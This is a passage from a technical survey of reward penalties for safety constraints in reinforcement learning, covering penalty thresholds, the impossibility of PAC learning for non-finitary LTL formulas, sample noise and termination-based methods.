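Under the formula, the agent should take the safe route at start 1, because that route succeeds with probability 1 and the short one with probability 1 − p. At start 2 it should leave, because a 0.9 probability of success is better than 0. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, any C between 3.9 and 8.1 makes the agent choose correctly at both starts, but with p = 0.01 no C does. An agent trained with C = 5 accepts a 1 per cent risk at start 1 to save 15 steps, and an agent trained with C = 50 never leaves start 2.

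The required penalty rises as the shortcut gets safer. The agent saves 15 steps almost every time and incurs the penalty only with probability p, so C has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. A higher discount factor helps because it reduces the value of saving steps. At γ = 0.995, a penalty between 6.2 and 8.9 works for p = 0.01, but no penalty works for p = 0.001. Separate penalties for the two hazards would also solve the problem, but the designer would have to know the risks in advance to choose them.

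### What the penalty adds

The penalty is there to repair damage that the discount does. With γ = 0.95 and no penalty, the agent at start 1 takes the shortcut whenever p is below 0.54. Without discounting there is nothing to repair. Let S be the probability that the agent reaches the goal safely, V the probability that it enters a hazard, and N the probability that it does neither. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls S the reach-avoid probability: the chance that the agent arrives at some finite time and has touched no hazard on the way. If a run ends at the goal, S is the satisfaction probability of the formula. The undiscounted 1-or-0 reward has an expected return of exactly S. With a penalty, the expected return becomes

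S − CV = 1 − N − (1 + C)V

because S, V and N add up to 1. The formula treats the two kinds of failure alike, but the penalty makes a run that ends in the hazard 1 + C times as bad as one that never arrives. In the undiscounted version of the example, the plain reward already gives the right answer at both starts, and a penalty can only distort it. It does so at start 2 as soon as C exceeds 9.

The distortion disappears if N is 0 for every policy worth considering, for example when every run must end in either success or a violation. The return is then 1 − (1 + C)V, and the policies rank in the same order for every C ≥ 0. Whether the agent can choose to do nothing therefore matters a great deal for the theorems below.

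### When every action has a certain outcome

The trouble at start 1 also depends on chance. In a deterministic environment, a route either meets the hazard or does not, and an agent gains nothing from a shortcut that fails. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for an objective that counts only safe arrival. Without discounting, any action that keeps safe arrival possible is optimal, while with discounting the action must also lie on a fastest safe route. From a state with no safe way to the target, the discounted and undiscounted values are both 0. Discounting therefore only breaks ties between successful plans in this setting, and no penalty is needed.

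Most task rewards include more than a reward for reaching the goal. If a walking robot is also rewarded for speed, a fast run that ends in a fall can earn more than a slow one that doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty that is always large enough for this case. The paper calls a state irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but a violation is unavoidable, as when a car is so fast and so close to a pedestrian that it will hit them even with the brakes fully on. It assumes that transitions are deterministic and that there is a horizon H* within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is the time it takes to stop.

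After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C at every later step, which amounts to a single charge of C/(1 − γ). If task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the agent never prefers an unsafe action as long as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

The proof compares the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can get at most r_max per step for H* steps and then −C per step forever, for a total of (r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*)/(1 − γ). After a safe action, it can stay safe forever and get at least r_min per step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The bound on C follows from requiring the first total to be smaller than the second.

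For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of 10 steps requires a C of about 0.11 per step, or 11 as a single charge. A horizon of 100 steps requires 1.7 per step, and one of 1,000 steps requires about 23,000 per step, because the violation is then so far away that discounting reduces its penalty to almost nothing. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, since few environments give the maximum reward at every step before a violation and the minimum everywhere else.

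*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related theorem in control theory. It also assumes deterministic transitions and a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take to occur. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty for which every optimal controller never fails and earns as much reward as is possible without failing. Any larger penalty also works, because a controller that never fails never incurs it.

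They also show that most of the required penalty offsets side effects of a task reward chosen for convenience. Their numerical example is a simplified satellite, with γ = 0.6, that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns 1 at its target orbit and nothing anywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite on its way to a crash can collect reward as it passes through that height. If it instead loses reward for high speed and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because staying in orbit now loses reward and crashing stops the loss.

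Like the bound of Thomas and colleagues, this threshold grows exponentially with the time between losing control and failing. Massiani and colleagues conclude that a designer should penalise the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. In their example of a robot driving on a shelf, the penalty would apply when the robot crosses the edge, not when it hits the floor.

Both theorems guarantee only the safety part of a formula. A robot that stands still forever is safe, and whether it goes to the goal depends on the task reward. This causes little trouble in a deterministic environment. If a safe way to the goal exists and the reward for reaching it is large enough, the agent takes it regardless of the size of C.

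Thomas and colleagues tested the penalty on four simulated robots: a hopper, an ant, a humanoid and a half-cheetah. A violation was a fall or, for the half-cheetah, contact between its head and the ground, and it ended the episode. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have built the safety requirement into the task reward. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment, uses it to predict 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far. On average over five runs per robot, its returns were similar to or better than those of four safe-learning methods that use no model, with a fraction of their violations.

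That comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of having a model. A better comparison is the same model-based algorithm with C = 0, which learned about as fast but had more violations, so the penalty does appear to prevent some. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task. In the theory, every sufficiently large C gives the same best policies, so the slowdown must come from the learning process.

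### When chance remains

In a stochastic environment even a careful agent sometimes pays the penalty, and raising C then lowers the value of good actions as well as bad ones. Thomas and colleagues run into this when they sketch an extension of their bound in an appendix. They count an action as unacceptable if the agent, however well it behaves afterwards, will violate the constraint with probability at least p. They assume that every unacceptable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. One of the resulting conditions is

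C > (r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min) / (qγ^H − p)

The denominator shows the effect of raising C. Each extra unit of penalty lowers the value of the bad action by at least qγ^H and that of the good action by at most p, in the same units, so it helps only if qγ^H is larger than p. But Thomas and colleagues also note that q is not always larger than p. When it isn't, the denominator is negative, and if r_max is positive, no penalty satisfies the inequality from which the formula was derived. The argument can work only where acceptable actions are much less risky than unacceptable ones. Thomas and colleagues present the extension as an outline and leave experiments on stochastic systems to future work.

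Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to random disturbances as long as the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. Where it can't, they expect penalties to make the resulting controller worse. The example doesn't fit neatly into either case. The agent at start 2 can avoid all risk by staying put, so a large penalty gives the correct solution to the constrained task "never take any risk, and otherwise earn what you can", but that solution has a satisfaction probability of 0.

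A designer might instead tolerate a small risk. A penalty handles this badly too, and Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example. One action is safe and pays nothing, while the other pays 1 and leads to failure. With the risk limit they choose, the best permitted policy takes the risky action one time in ten. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and if it is above 10, never. At exactly 10 all mixtures have the same value, so nothing steers the agent to the one that the designer wanted. (The Lagrange multiplier λ of a constrained MDP meets the same difficulty.)

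Suppose that at start 2 the designer allows a violation probability of 0.05, half the risk of the only route. The agent could toss a coin once, take the route if it lands heads and otherwise stay for ever, which gives a risk of 0.05 and a 0.45 chance of success. But it must remember the toss. If it tosses again at every step, heads will come up eventually and the risk is back to 0.1, however much the coin favours staying. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses an example of this kind to prove that, under a limit on the violation probability, policies that may change over time can beat fixed ones in the probability of reaching the target by a margin arbitrarily close to 1. A discounted reward with a fixed penalty always has a best policy that is fixed and needs no coin, so the designer cannot count on any C to produce this mixture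 of going and staying.

### A penalty for random environments

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for random outcomes from the start. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that guarantees that the optimal policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. In its setting there is no discounting, unsafe states end the run, and a policy that might go on forever has an unboundedly low value, for instance because each step has a negative reward. Every optimal policy therefore eventually ends the run in either a safe state or an unsafe one.

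Two properties of the environment enter the formula. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps, over all starting states and all policies that finish, before a run ends. Controllability, written κ here because C already stands for the penalty, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, take the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most. κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. (Two different but equally safe routes would make κ zero, so the definition is useful only for pairs that differ in risk.) The Minmax penalty is then

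C = (R_max − R_min) · D/κ

or −R_min, the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger.

The reasoning is the same as for start 1. A riskier policy can gain the agent at most R_max − R_min on each of D steps, but it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least κ. The penalty C must therefore be large enough that κC exceeds the total gain.

The paper's example is a chain of four states in which every step has a reward of −1. If actions always have their intended effect, the agent can end the run in the unsafe state after one step or at the goal after two, and a penalty above 2 makes it choose the goal. If each action instead has the opposite effect with probability p, κ is |1 − 2p|. As p approaches one half, the two actions become almost equally risky and the required penalty grows without limit.

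The constructed example shows how the theorem removes the conflict between the two starts. With no discount and a reward of −0.1 per step, staying at start 2 for ever gives a total reward of minus infinity, so the agent sets out however large C is. At start 1 with p = 0.01, the agent prefers the safe route once C exceeds about 149, so every penalty above 149 produces the right behaviour at both starts. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, D = 20 and κ = 0.01, the theorem's formula gives a much larger figure, 2,200. D/κ combines the longest run with the least distinguishable pair of policies, and it has to cover every possible task reward.

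The 2023 paper presents its formula as the exact threshold. In *ROSARL*, a later poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim only that diameter and controllability give bounds on the Minmax penalty. They add that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The gap between 149 and 2,200 is consistent with this weaker claim.

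### Estimating the penalty during training

D and κ are unknown while an agent is still learning, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty from the agent's own value estimates. As it trains, the agent records the highest and lowest of these estimates, which roughly indicate how much there is to gain or lose in a run. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest. This amounts to setting κ to 1, as if outcomes were certain. If the agent keeps entering unsafe states by accident, the value estimates for nearby states fall, and the penalty grows.

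Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep this rule and stress that it works with any standard algorithm and adds no setting to tune. That is a practical advantage, but the rule's penalty can be far smaller than the theoretical one. In the original, discounted version of the two-start example, the learned state values all lie between 0 and 1, so the rule gives a penalty of about 1, or somewhat more if early estimates fell below 0. The agent then correctly goes at start 2, but it also takes the shortcut at start 1 for all three values of p in the table. The theorem does not cover the discounted case, but deep reinforcement learning nearly always uses discounting.

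The first of the 2023 experiments uses a small grid in which the agent must walk around a patch of lava. The agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a random action replaces its own with probability 0.25. Over 70 runs with fixed penalties from 0 to 5, agents trained with small penalties often ended in the lava, while those trained with large penalties took longer to learn. The learned penalty was a reasonable compromise between avoiding the lava and learning quickly. It also increased as the researchers raised the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.5, which is the direction the theory predicts.

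The harder test uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A robot drives to a goal among obstacles, and the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared four algorithms over 10 runs each, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps. TRPO is a standard algorithm with no special treatment of safety. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO count collisions as a separate cost, which was limited to 0 in this test. The fourth algorithm is TRPO with the learned penalty.

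The first three earned high returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision, even though two of them had a cost limit of zero. TRPO with the learned penalty had far fewer collisions and lower returns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower returns to the task reward, which rewards the robot for moving towards the goal and so favours direct, risky paths. They add that the robot still completes its task in the trajectories. However, their failure rate counts only collisions, so a robot that avoided collisions for 1,000 steps without reaching the goal would have a perfect score. The experiment supports the claim that the learned penalty reduces violations, but measuring how often the robot satisfies the formula would require the share of runs that reach the goal and avoid every obstacle.

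In the original version of the task, a collision does not end the episode, so the theorem does not apply. With the usual cost limit of 25 for the two constrained methods, the learned penalty still gave the fewest violations during training, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding the obstacles. Many temporal-logic tasks are closer to this version, since a robot can usually carry on after a violation. A designer can end the run when the automaton reaches its sink state, which restores the theorem's condition that a violation ends the episode.

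### As safe as possible, or as likely as possible to succeed

Within its assumptions, the Minmax penalty gives the policy that the formula requires, provided that every safe ending counts as a success. Every run ends, so N is 0, and a policy that minimises the chance of an unsafe ending also maximises the chance of a safe one. This result depends on the return from waiting falling without limit, and discounting puts a limit on it. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of −0.1 per step, staying put for ever gives a return of only −2. The agent at start 2 then stays put once C exceeds about 26, while start 1 with p = 0.01 needs a C of about 145, so again no single penalty works.

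*RECREG* (2026) also aims at the safest policy, but doesn't require that runs end. It uses eventual discounting, applying the discount only when the agent is in an unsafe state, so a first violation carries the same penalty on step 10,000 as on step 1. The paper proves that the best policy under this scheme is maximally safe, if at least one policy has some chance of staying safe. This suits a backup controller meant only to prevent violations. At start 2, the maximally safe policy is to stay put.

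*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a theorem that, with ordinary discounting, any gap between the reward in violating states and the reward elsewhere makes the optimal policy the safest one. The theorem relies on an assumption about the environment. Without one, the earlier example of a small risk repeated for ever would contradict it, however large the gap. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns only the probability of not violating safety, which a policy can maximise without ever reaching a goal.

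As C grows towards infinity, the agent minimises V first and only then considers anything else, which is called a lexicographic ordering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares this rule with a finite penalty in a drawing of an agent that must get past an unsafe region. The agent takes a shorter path through part of the region under the penalty, and a longer path around it under the lexicographic rule. The lexicographic rule describes the task better for a designer who considers any avoidable risk unacceptable. However, following that rule is still a different task from maximising S, as start 2 shows, and an engineer who wants the rule should state it explicitly rather than rely on a large C.

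An unlimited penalty also works only if at least one policy has no chance of violating the constraint. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a cost limit, analyses a penalty of n as n grows without bound. If the best policy in the limit still has a finite value, it violates the constraint with probability 0. If every policy has some chance of a violation, every policy's value falls to minus infinity, so a policy with a 1 per cent risk ends up with the same value as one with a 90 per cent risk. The corridor robot avoids this problem only because it cannot slip while it waits.

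*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* instead handles such states by having the designer set a required probability of safe arrival. Where the agent can meet the requirement, it looks for the minimum-cost policy that does so. Where it can't, it prioritises raising the probability as far as possible. With a requirement of 0.95, the agent at start 1 would take the safe route if p were 0.1 and could take the shortcut if p were 0.01. The agent at start 2 would set out, because a 0.9 chance of success is the best it can get.

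## How penalties change the amount of experience needed

The thresholds in the previous section were calculated from known probabilities. A learning agent has to discover those probabilities by acting. A penalty can make this faster or slower, but one limit stays the same whatever the penalty.

### A limit that no penalty removes

Because outcomes are random, no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best policy every time. The usual requirement is that it be *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best, where the user picks ε and δ. The number of samples it needs must be bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, since nobody knows them in advance.

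Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for LTL they exist only for *finitary* formulas, which can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "No hazard for the next two steps" is finitary. F goal is not, because the goal may always come later. G ¬hazard and φ = F goal ∧ G ¬hazard are not finitary either. The theorem holds even if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state. Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm works for all safety formulas.

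The proof uses two environments. Both start in a state g with two actions, a₁ and a₂. In the first environment, a₁ leads to the goal with probability p and a₂ leads to the hazard with probability p. In the second, the two actions are swapped. With probability 1 − p the agent stays in g, and it can never leave the goal or the hazard. However small p is, an agent that always takes the action that leads to the goal satisfies φ with probability 1, and one that always takes the other action satisfies it with probability 0.

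A single observed exit from g reveals which environment the agent is in. But N samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − p)^N, and in that case the data are the same in both environments. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the twins add up to 1, so for ε below one half no policy can be within ε of the best in both. An algorithm that has seen no exit is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them. Its overall failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)^N, and keeping this below δ requires

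N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 15 samples at p = 0.1, 1,600 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 10⁻⁶. No fixed N is large enough for every p.

To extend the result to every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues show that each has a pattern of labels that makes the formula either true or false if repeated for ever. After any finite number of repetitions, a suitable ending could still reverse that outcome. For G ¬hazard, the pattern is a step without the hazard and the ending is a step into it. They label the loop at g with the pattern, so one exit continues it for ever and the other breaks it.

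The theorem does not apply to a formula with a deadline, because a sufficiently rare event then has little effect on the probability of satisfying the formula. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a horizon of 500 steps, the wrong action reaches the hazard with probability 0.0005, so for "no hazard within 500 steps" both actions are well within ε = 0.1 of the best. The learner can meet its guarantee without telling them apart, which does not help a designer who cares about the one-in-a-million event. With a penalty of 1,000, the two actions would differ by 0.5 in expected return, but the learner would need more samples to detect that difference and keep its guarantee. The sample bound that Yang and colleagues use for finitary formulas has a term in 1/ε² for rewards between 0 and 1. For a penalty C, rescaling a range of 1 + C to that interval divides ε by 1 + C, so with C = 1,000 the term grows about a millionfold.

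### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards, including the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues, with three standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA(λ)). One test used the formula "eventually reach the goal" in the twin environment, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each pair of values, they ran the algorithm repeatedly to estimate how often it returned a policy within ε = 0.1 of the best.

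Yang and colleagues' main plot shows results for the method of Bozkurt and colleagues with Q-learning. For each p, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increases, and smaller values of p require more samples. A second plot shows the number of samples needed to reach a success rate of 0.9, which Yang and colleagues describe as growing exponentially as p shrinks. The theoretical minimum grows more slowly, in proportion to 1/p, so a transition that is ten times rarer takes at least about ten times as many samples. The other combinations gave similar results, as did a second environment, a grid with cells that hold the agent in place and cells that trap it.

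Each algorithm eventually learned the right policy. But after 10,000 samples, someone who doesn't know p cannot tell which curve applies, and so cannot tell whether the success rate is near 0 or near 1.

### A violation that nobody has seen

Suppose a designer subtracts C from the reward whenever the agent enters the hazard. Until the agent first enters it, the data contain no penalty, and training with C = 1 is identical to training with C = 1,000,000. The designer may know how bad a rare violation would be, but the learner also needs to know which actions make it likely, and it cannot learn this from the data before a violation has happened.

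After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With C = 1,000, that rate would mean an average penalty of 3 per episode, three times the reward for reaching the goal. But the average penalty in the data is 0, so the agent may keep taking the risky route for thousands of episodes until a single violation overturns its estimates.

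The agent can need a lot of experience even when the penalty C is large enough. At start 1 in the previous section, the shortcut had a risk of 0.001, and the agent needed a penalty of 480 to prefer the safe route. Even with that penalty, the agent would need about 1,000 trips along the shortcut, on average, to meet the hazard once.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

The theorem applies to learners that know nothing about the transition probabilities. If the designer knows just that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, then p in the twin environments cannot be smaller than p_min and the bound on N is finite. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that has a PAC guarantee under this assumption, and to another that requires knowing how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. They also mention a best-effort approach for "eventually" formulas,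 in which the algorithm runs for a fixed time and then reports the ε it has achieved. That ε may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, base their guarantee on the ε-recurrence time, T. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which the run has visited every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε, under the slowest policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. A run of T steps therefore usually shows what the infinite run would do.

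The algorithm builds a model of the environment. It counts an action in a state as known after trying it there k times, where k is large enough to estimate the transition probabilities to within ε/(|S|T) and |S| is the number of states. Until then, the model treats the action as certain to succeed. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for the model, follows it for T steps and updates the counts. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unknown action. With high probability, the final policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

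Optimism about untried actions drives the exploration, so the algorithm tries an unknown action because it has no evidence against it yet. With a safety formula, it may have to try a dangerous action k times before it has enough evidence that the action is dangerous. The guarantee applies only to the final policy and does not limit the number of falls during training.

T is also hard to know in advance. Perez and colleagues derive an upper limit on it from p_min. For the corridor robot in the opening section, with nine product states and p_min = 0.1, this limit is about 54 billion steps for ε = 0.1, while the true figure is several thousand. A designer with a good estimate of how quickly the system settles can therefore get a usable guarantee, but knowing only p_min gives one that is valid but useless in practice.

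### What failed runs can teach

If the agent is rewarded only for acceptance, every failed run has a return of 0, whether it entered the hazard on step 2 or avoided it for 75 steps. Many deep reinforcement learning methods make an action more likely if the run went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. When all runs in a batch return 0, none went better or worse than expected, so the policy does not change.

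Suppose an untrained agent completes its task once in 10,000 episodes and reaches the sink state in half of them. If the only reward is for acceptance, just one of those episodes has a nonzero return. Adding a penalty at the sink raises that number to about 5,000.

This is why Abate and colleagues add a reward of −1 for reaching a sink state. Some of their test tasks require the agent to visit several letters on a grid in the right order while avoiding another letter, and an untrained agent would rarely complete one by chance. To address the same shortage of feedback, they also train in stages, beginning with formulas as simple as "eventually a", which makes early success more common. They justify the −1 from practical experience and give no figure for how much it helps.

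*Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) reports training a robot arm with and without a penalty for breaking safety constraints such as those on collisions. Under one type of controller, the arm reached a reward of 100 by 12,000 steps with the penalty and took up to 20,000 steps without it. Without the penalty, the learning curves were noisier. Under another type of controller, the arm kept getting stuck in episodes that ended early in a collision. These tasks involve frequent contact, so collisions were common early in training and provided plenty of data about the penalty.

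A small penalty can even widen the range of things an agent tries. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks such as moving objects around a simulated household by text commands. Their agents tended to repeat an impossible command until the episode ended, so the researchers subtracted a small amount from the reward whenever an observation duplicated one from earlier in the same episode. An impossible command typically produces the same error message each time, so every such command was penalised from the second error onwards. Agents trained with this penalty succeeded more often than those trained with recent alternatives, and issued fewer invalid and repeated commands.

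But a repeated observation differs from a safety violation because it happens constantly and the agent loses nothing by avoiding it. If a stairwell lies beside the only route to the goal, the agent seldom falls in, but it can't reach the goal while staying well clear of the stairwell.

### The cost in noise

A large penalty makes returns noisy. Suppose that 1 per cent of episodes end in a violation and pay −1,000. The penalty alone then gives the return a standard deviation of

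1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

Now suppose that the agent wants to know whether a change to its policy has raised its success rate by 0.1, with the violation rate unchanged. If reaching the goal pays 1, that is a difference of 0.1 in the average return. The standard error of an average over n episodes is the standard deviation divided by √n, so bringing it down to 0.1 takes (99.5/0.1)², or about 990,000 episodes. Measured alone, success at a rate near one half has a standard deviation of 0.5, and (0.5/0.1)² = 25 episodes are enough. (Comparing two policies with this precision takes twice as many episodes from each, with or without the penalty.)

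| Penalty C | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 10 | 130 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 990,000 |

The table assumes a success rate of one half and a violation rate of 1 per cent. Once the penalty C causes most of the noise, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to C², so doubling the penalty quadruples the number of episodes. A penalty of 1, the size that Abate and colleagues use, adds almost no noise at this violation rate.

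Raising C doesn't make changes in the violation rate easier to detect either. The agent needs about 9,900 episodes to notice a change of 0.1 percentage points, whether C is 10 or 1,000. With C = 1,000, the change shifts the average return by 1 and the standard deviation is 99.5. With C = 10, both figures are a hundred times smaller, so their ratio is the same. But the extra noise from a larger C makes it harder for the agent to learn anything else from the same return.

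Matching the reward to the formula sometimes requires large penalties. For the shortcut with a risk of 0.001, the penalty of 480 would require about 23,000 episodes to reach a standard error of 0.1. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives another reason why penalties become large. A smooth penalty function, such as the square of the excess cost, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. *CSPO* warns that large coefficients can amplify the variance of the updates and make the agent overly cautious, though this is a general observation and not a measured result.

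Practical algorithms reduce this problem but don't remove it. Most of them train a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state, so that the agent doesn't have to evaluate a policy from whole episodes alone. But the critic learns from the same penalised returns. If its predictions range over 1,000, an error of 1 per cent of that range is 10, or ten times the reward for the goal. Normalising the rewards doesn't help with this, because dividing them all by 100 also reduces the goal reward from 1 to 0.01.

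### Avoiding the hazard and never coming back

Noise that averages out over many trials does less harm if the agent keeps trying, but a penalty can make it stop. From start 2 in the previous section, without discounting, the only route succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in the hazard with probability 0.1. The agent can also stay put for a return of 0. With C = 8, the route has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the agent should take it.

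Suppose the agent keeps one estimate of the route's value, starting at 0, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. If the first attempt ends in the hazard, the estimate drops to −0.8, and staying put looks better. The agent then takes the route only when it picks an action at random. If it picks at random in one episode out of ten, with two actions to choose from, it takes the route about once in 20 episodes. It needs six successes in a row to raise the estimate above 0, which takes about 120 episodes. There is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of those six attempts ends in the hazard and lowers the estimate again.

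With C = 1, the same accident lowers the estimate to −0.1, and a single success corrects it after about 20 episodes. With no penalty, the estimate stays at 0, the same as for staying put, so the agent has no reason to avoid the route. The best policy is the same under all three penalties, but they differ in how long one accident keeps the agent away from it.

Violations can also limit exploration, in which case avoiding them helps. Suppose that a violation ends the episode or traps the agent, and that the goal is 100 steps away. If an untrained agent has a 5 per cent chance of a violation on each step, only about one episode in 170 reaches the goal. If the agent learns to cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, about six in ten do. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this effect in a task where the agent must cross a bridge to find the reward. Ordinary Q-learning entered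 unsafe states so often at first that it took many episodes to get across. Agents that estimated the risk of each action and kept it low saw much more of the environment in each episode.

Those agents controlled risk separately rather than through a penalty, but a penalty that teaches avoidance early can have the same benefit. Which effect is stronger depends on where the hazards are. Caution lets the agent travel further when the hazards are scattered over ground it doesn't need to enter, but keeps it near its starting point when they lie along the route to the goal, as at start 2.

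### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty

If the episode ends at a violation, the agent loses the reward it would have received afterwards, even with no explicit penalty. This implicit penalty needs no tuning and grows with the agent's ability, but it is 0 for an agent that has never found the goal. An explicit −1 therefore provides a penalty at the start of training, when the implicit one is missing and the agent most needs to learn what to avoid.

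*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that ending the episode at a violation speeds up learning. Episodes are shorter, there are fewer policies to search through, and the agent need not learn how to behave after a violation, since an ideal policy never commits one. This reasoning suits G ¬hazard well, because after a violation the agent can no longer succeed at the task in the remaining steps.

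Steps taken after a violation might still be useful as information about the environment. A corridor robot that enters cell 3 and carries on can walk back and discover how to reach cell 0. It gets no reward for this because the automaton is in the sink. But the effect of its actions on its position does not depend on the automaton, so a training program can work out what the automaton would have done if the robot had started from the same cell without an earlier violation. Ending the episode at the violation prevents the robot from collecting this experience.

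*CaT* (2024), short for *Constraints as Terminations*, raises a related objection for walking robots. If any violation ends the episode, the agent never learns how to recover from one, and exploration may suffer. The method instead makes the loss gradual. At each step it computes a number d between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the violation, and treats d as the probability that all future reward stops. The agent maximises the expected value of

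Σ γᵗ (1 − d₀)(1 − d₁)…(1 − d_t) r_t

If each step in violation reduces later reward by a fraction d = 0.1, a violation lasting ten steps leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of that reward. The agent can continue through the forbidden region but has a reason to leave it quickly. If several constraints fail at once, only the worst violation determines d.

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions on the Moon. Their robot spent up to ten times less time violating its soft constraints, for which d stays below 1, than a robot trained without constraints. It never violated its hard constraints, for which any violation stops all later reward. They stress that soft constraints remain preferences. The best policy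 will still accept a small violation if the extra reward is worth more than the risk of losing later reward, so we should expect some violations even after perfect training.

They also found that the method works badly with negative rewards. The factor 1 − d multiplies every reward, including penalties for using power or moving jerkily. If the robot would lose 2 for a jerky movement, and the movement also breaks a constraint with d = 0.5, it loses only 1. If the constraint is hard, it loses nothing. Violating a constraint therefore reduces the penalty, much as ending the Pac-Man game early spared the agent its remaining step penalties. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewrite each penalty as a bounded reward that is never negative, so that a violation can only reduce the robot's reward.

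### Measurements of penalty size and learning speed

The clearest test would be to train the same algorithm on the same formula many times, changing only C, and count the steps each run takes to reach a given satisfaction probability. There appears to be no such study from 2025 or 2026, but several older experiments come close.

The nearest test is the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, where the task amounts to "avoid the lava until you reach the goal". Learning was slower there with large penalties, as the calculations above would suggest. However, they rescaled the step counts for their graph, so the graph shows the direction of the effect but not its size in steps. They also used a single small grid and a table of values rather than a neural network, which might respond differently.

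*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied a penalty for a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. The penalty applied whenever a backup controller had to step in, not when the robot violated the constraint. Larger penalties made the agent safe sooner but lowered its return on the running task. This fits with the result from the lava grid, because "learning speed" can mean how soon the agent stops violating the constraint or how soon it masters the task, and a larger penalty may improve one but worsen the other.

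Two further experiments suggest that a middle range of penalty weights often works. In a grid world, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tested weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10. The three largest all produced high reward with few problems meeting the constraint, while 0.001 was little different from no penalty. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), weights of 0 and 0.1 left many violations in both test environments, and a weight of 10 often kept the agent from learning the task. The different results for a weight of 10 are unsurprising, since the weights multiply different quantities and the rewards have different scales.

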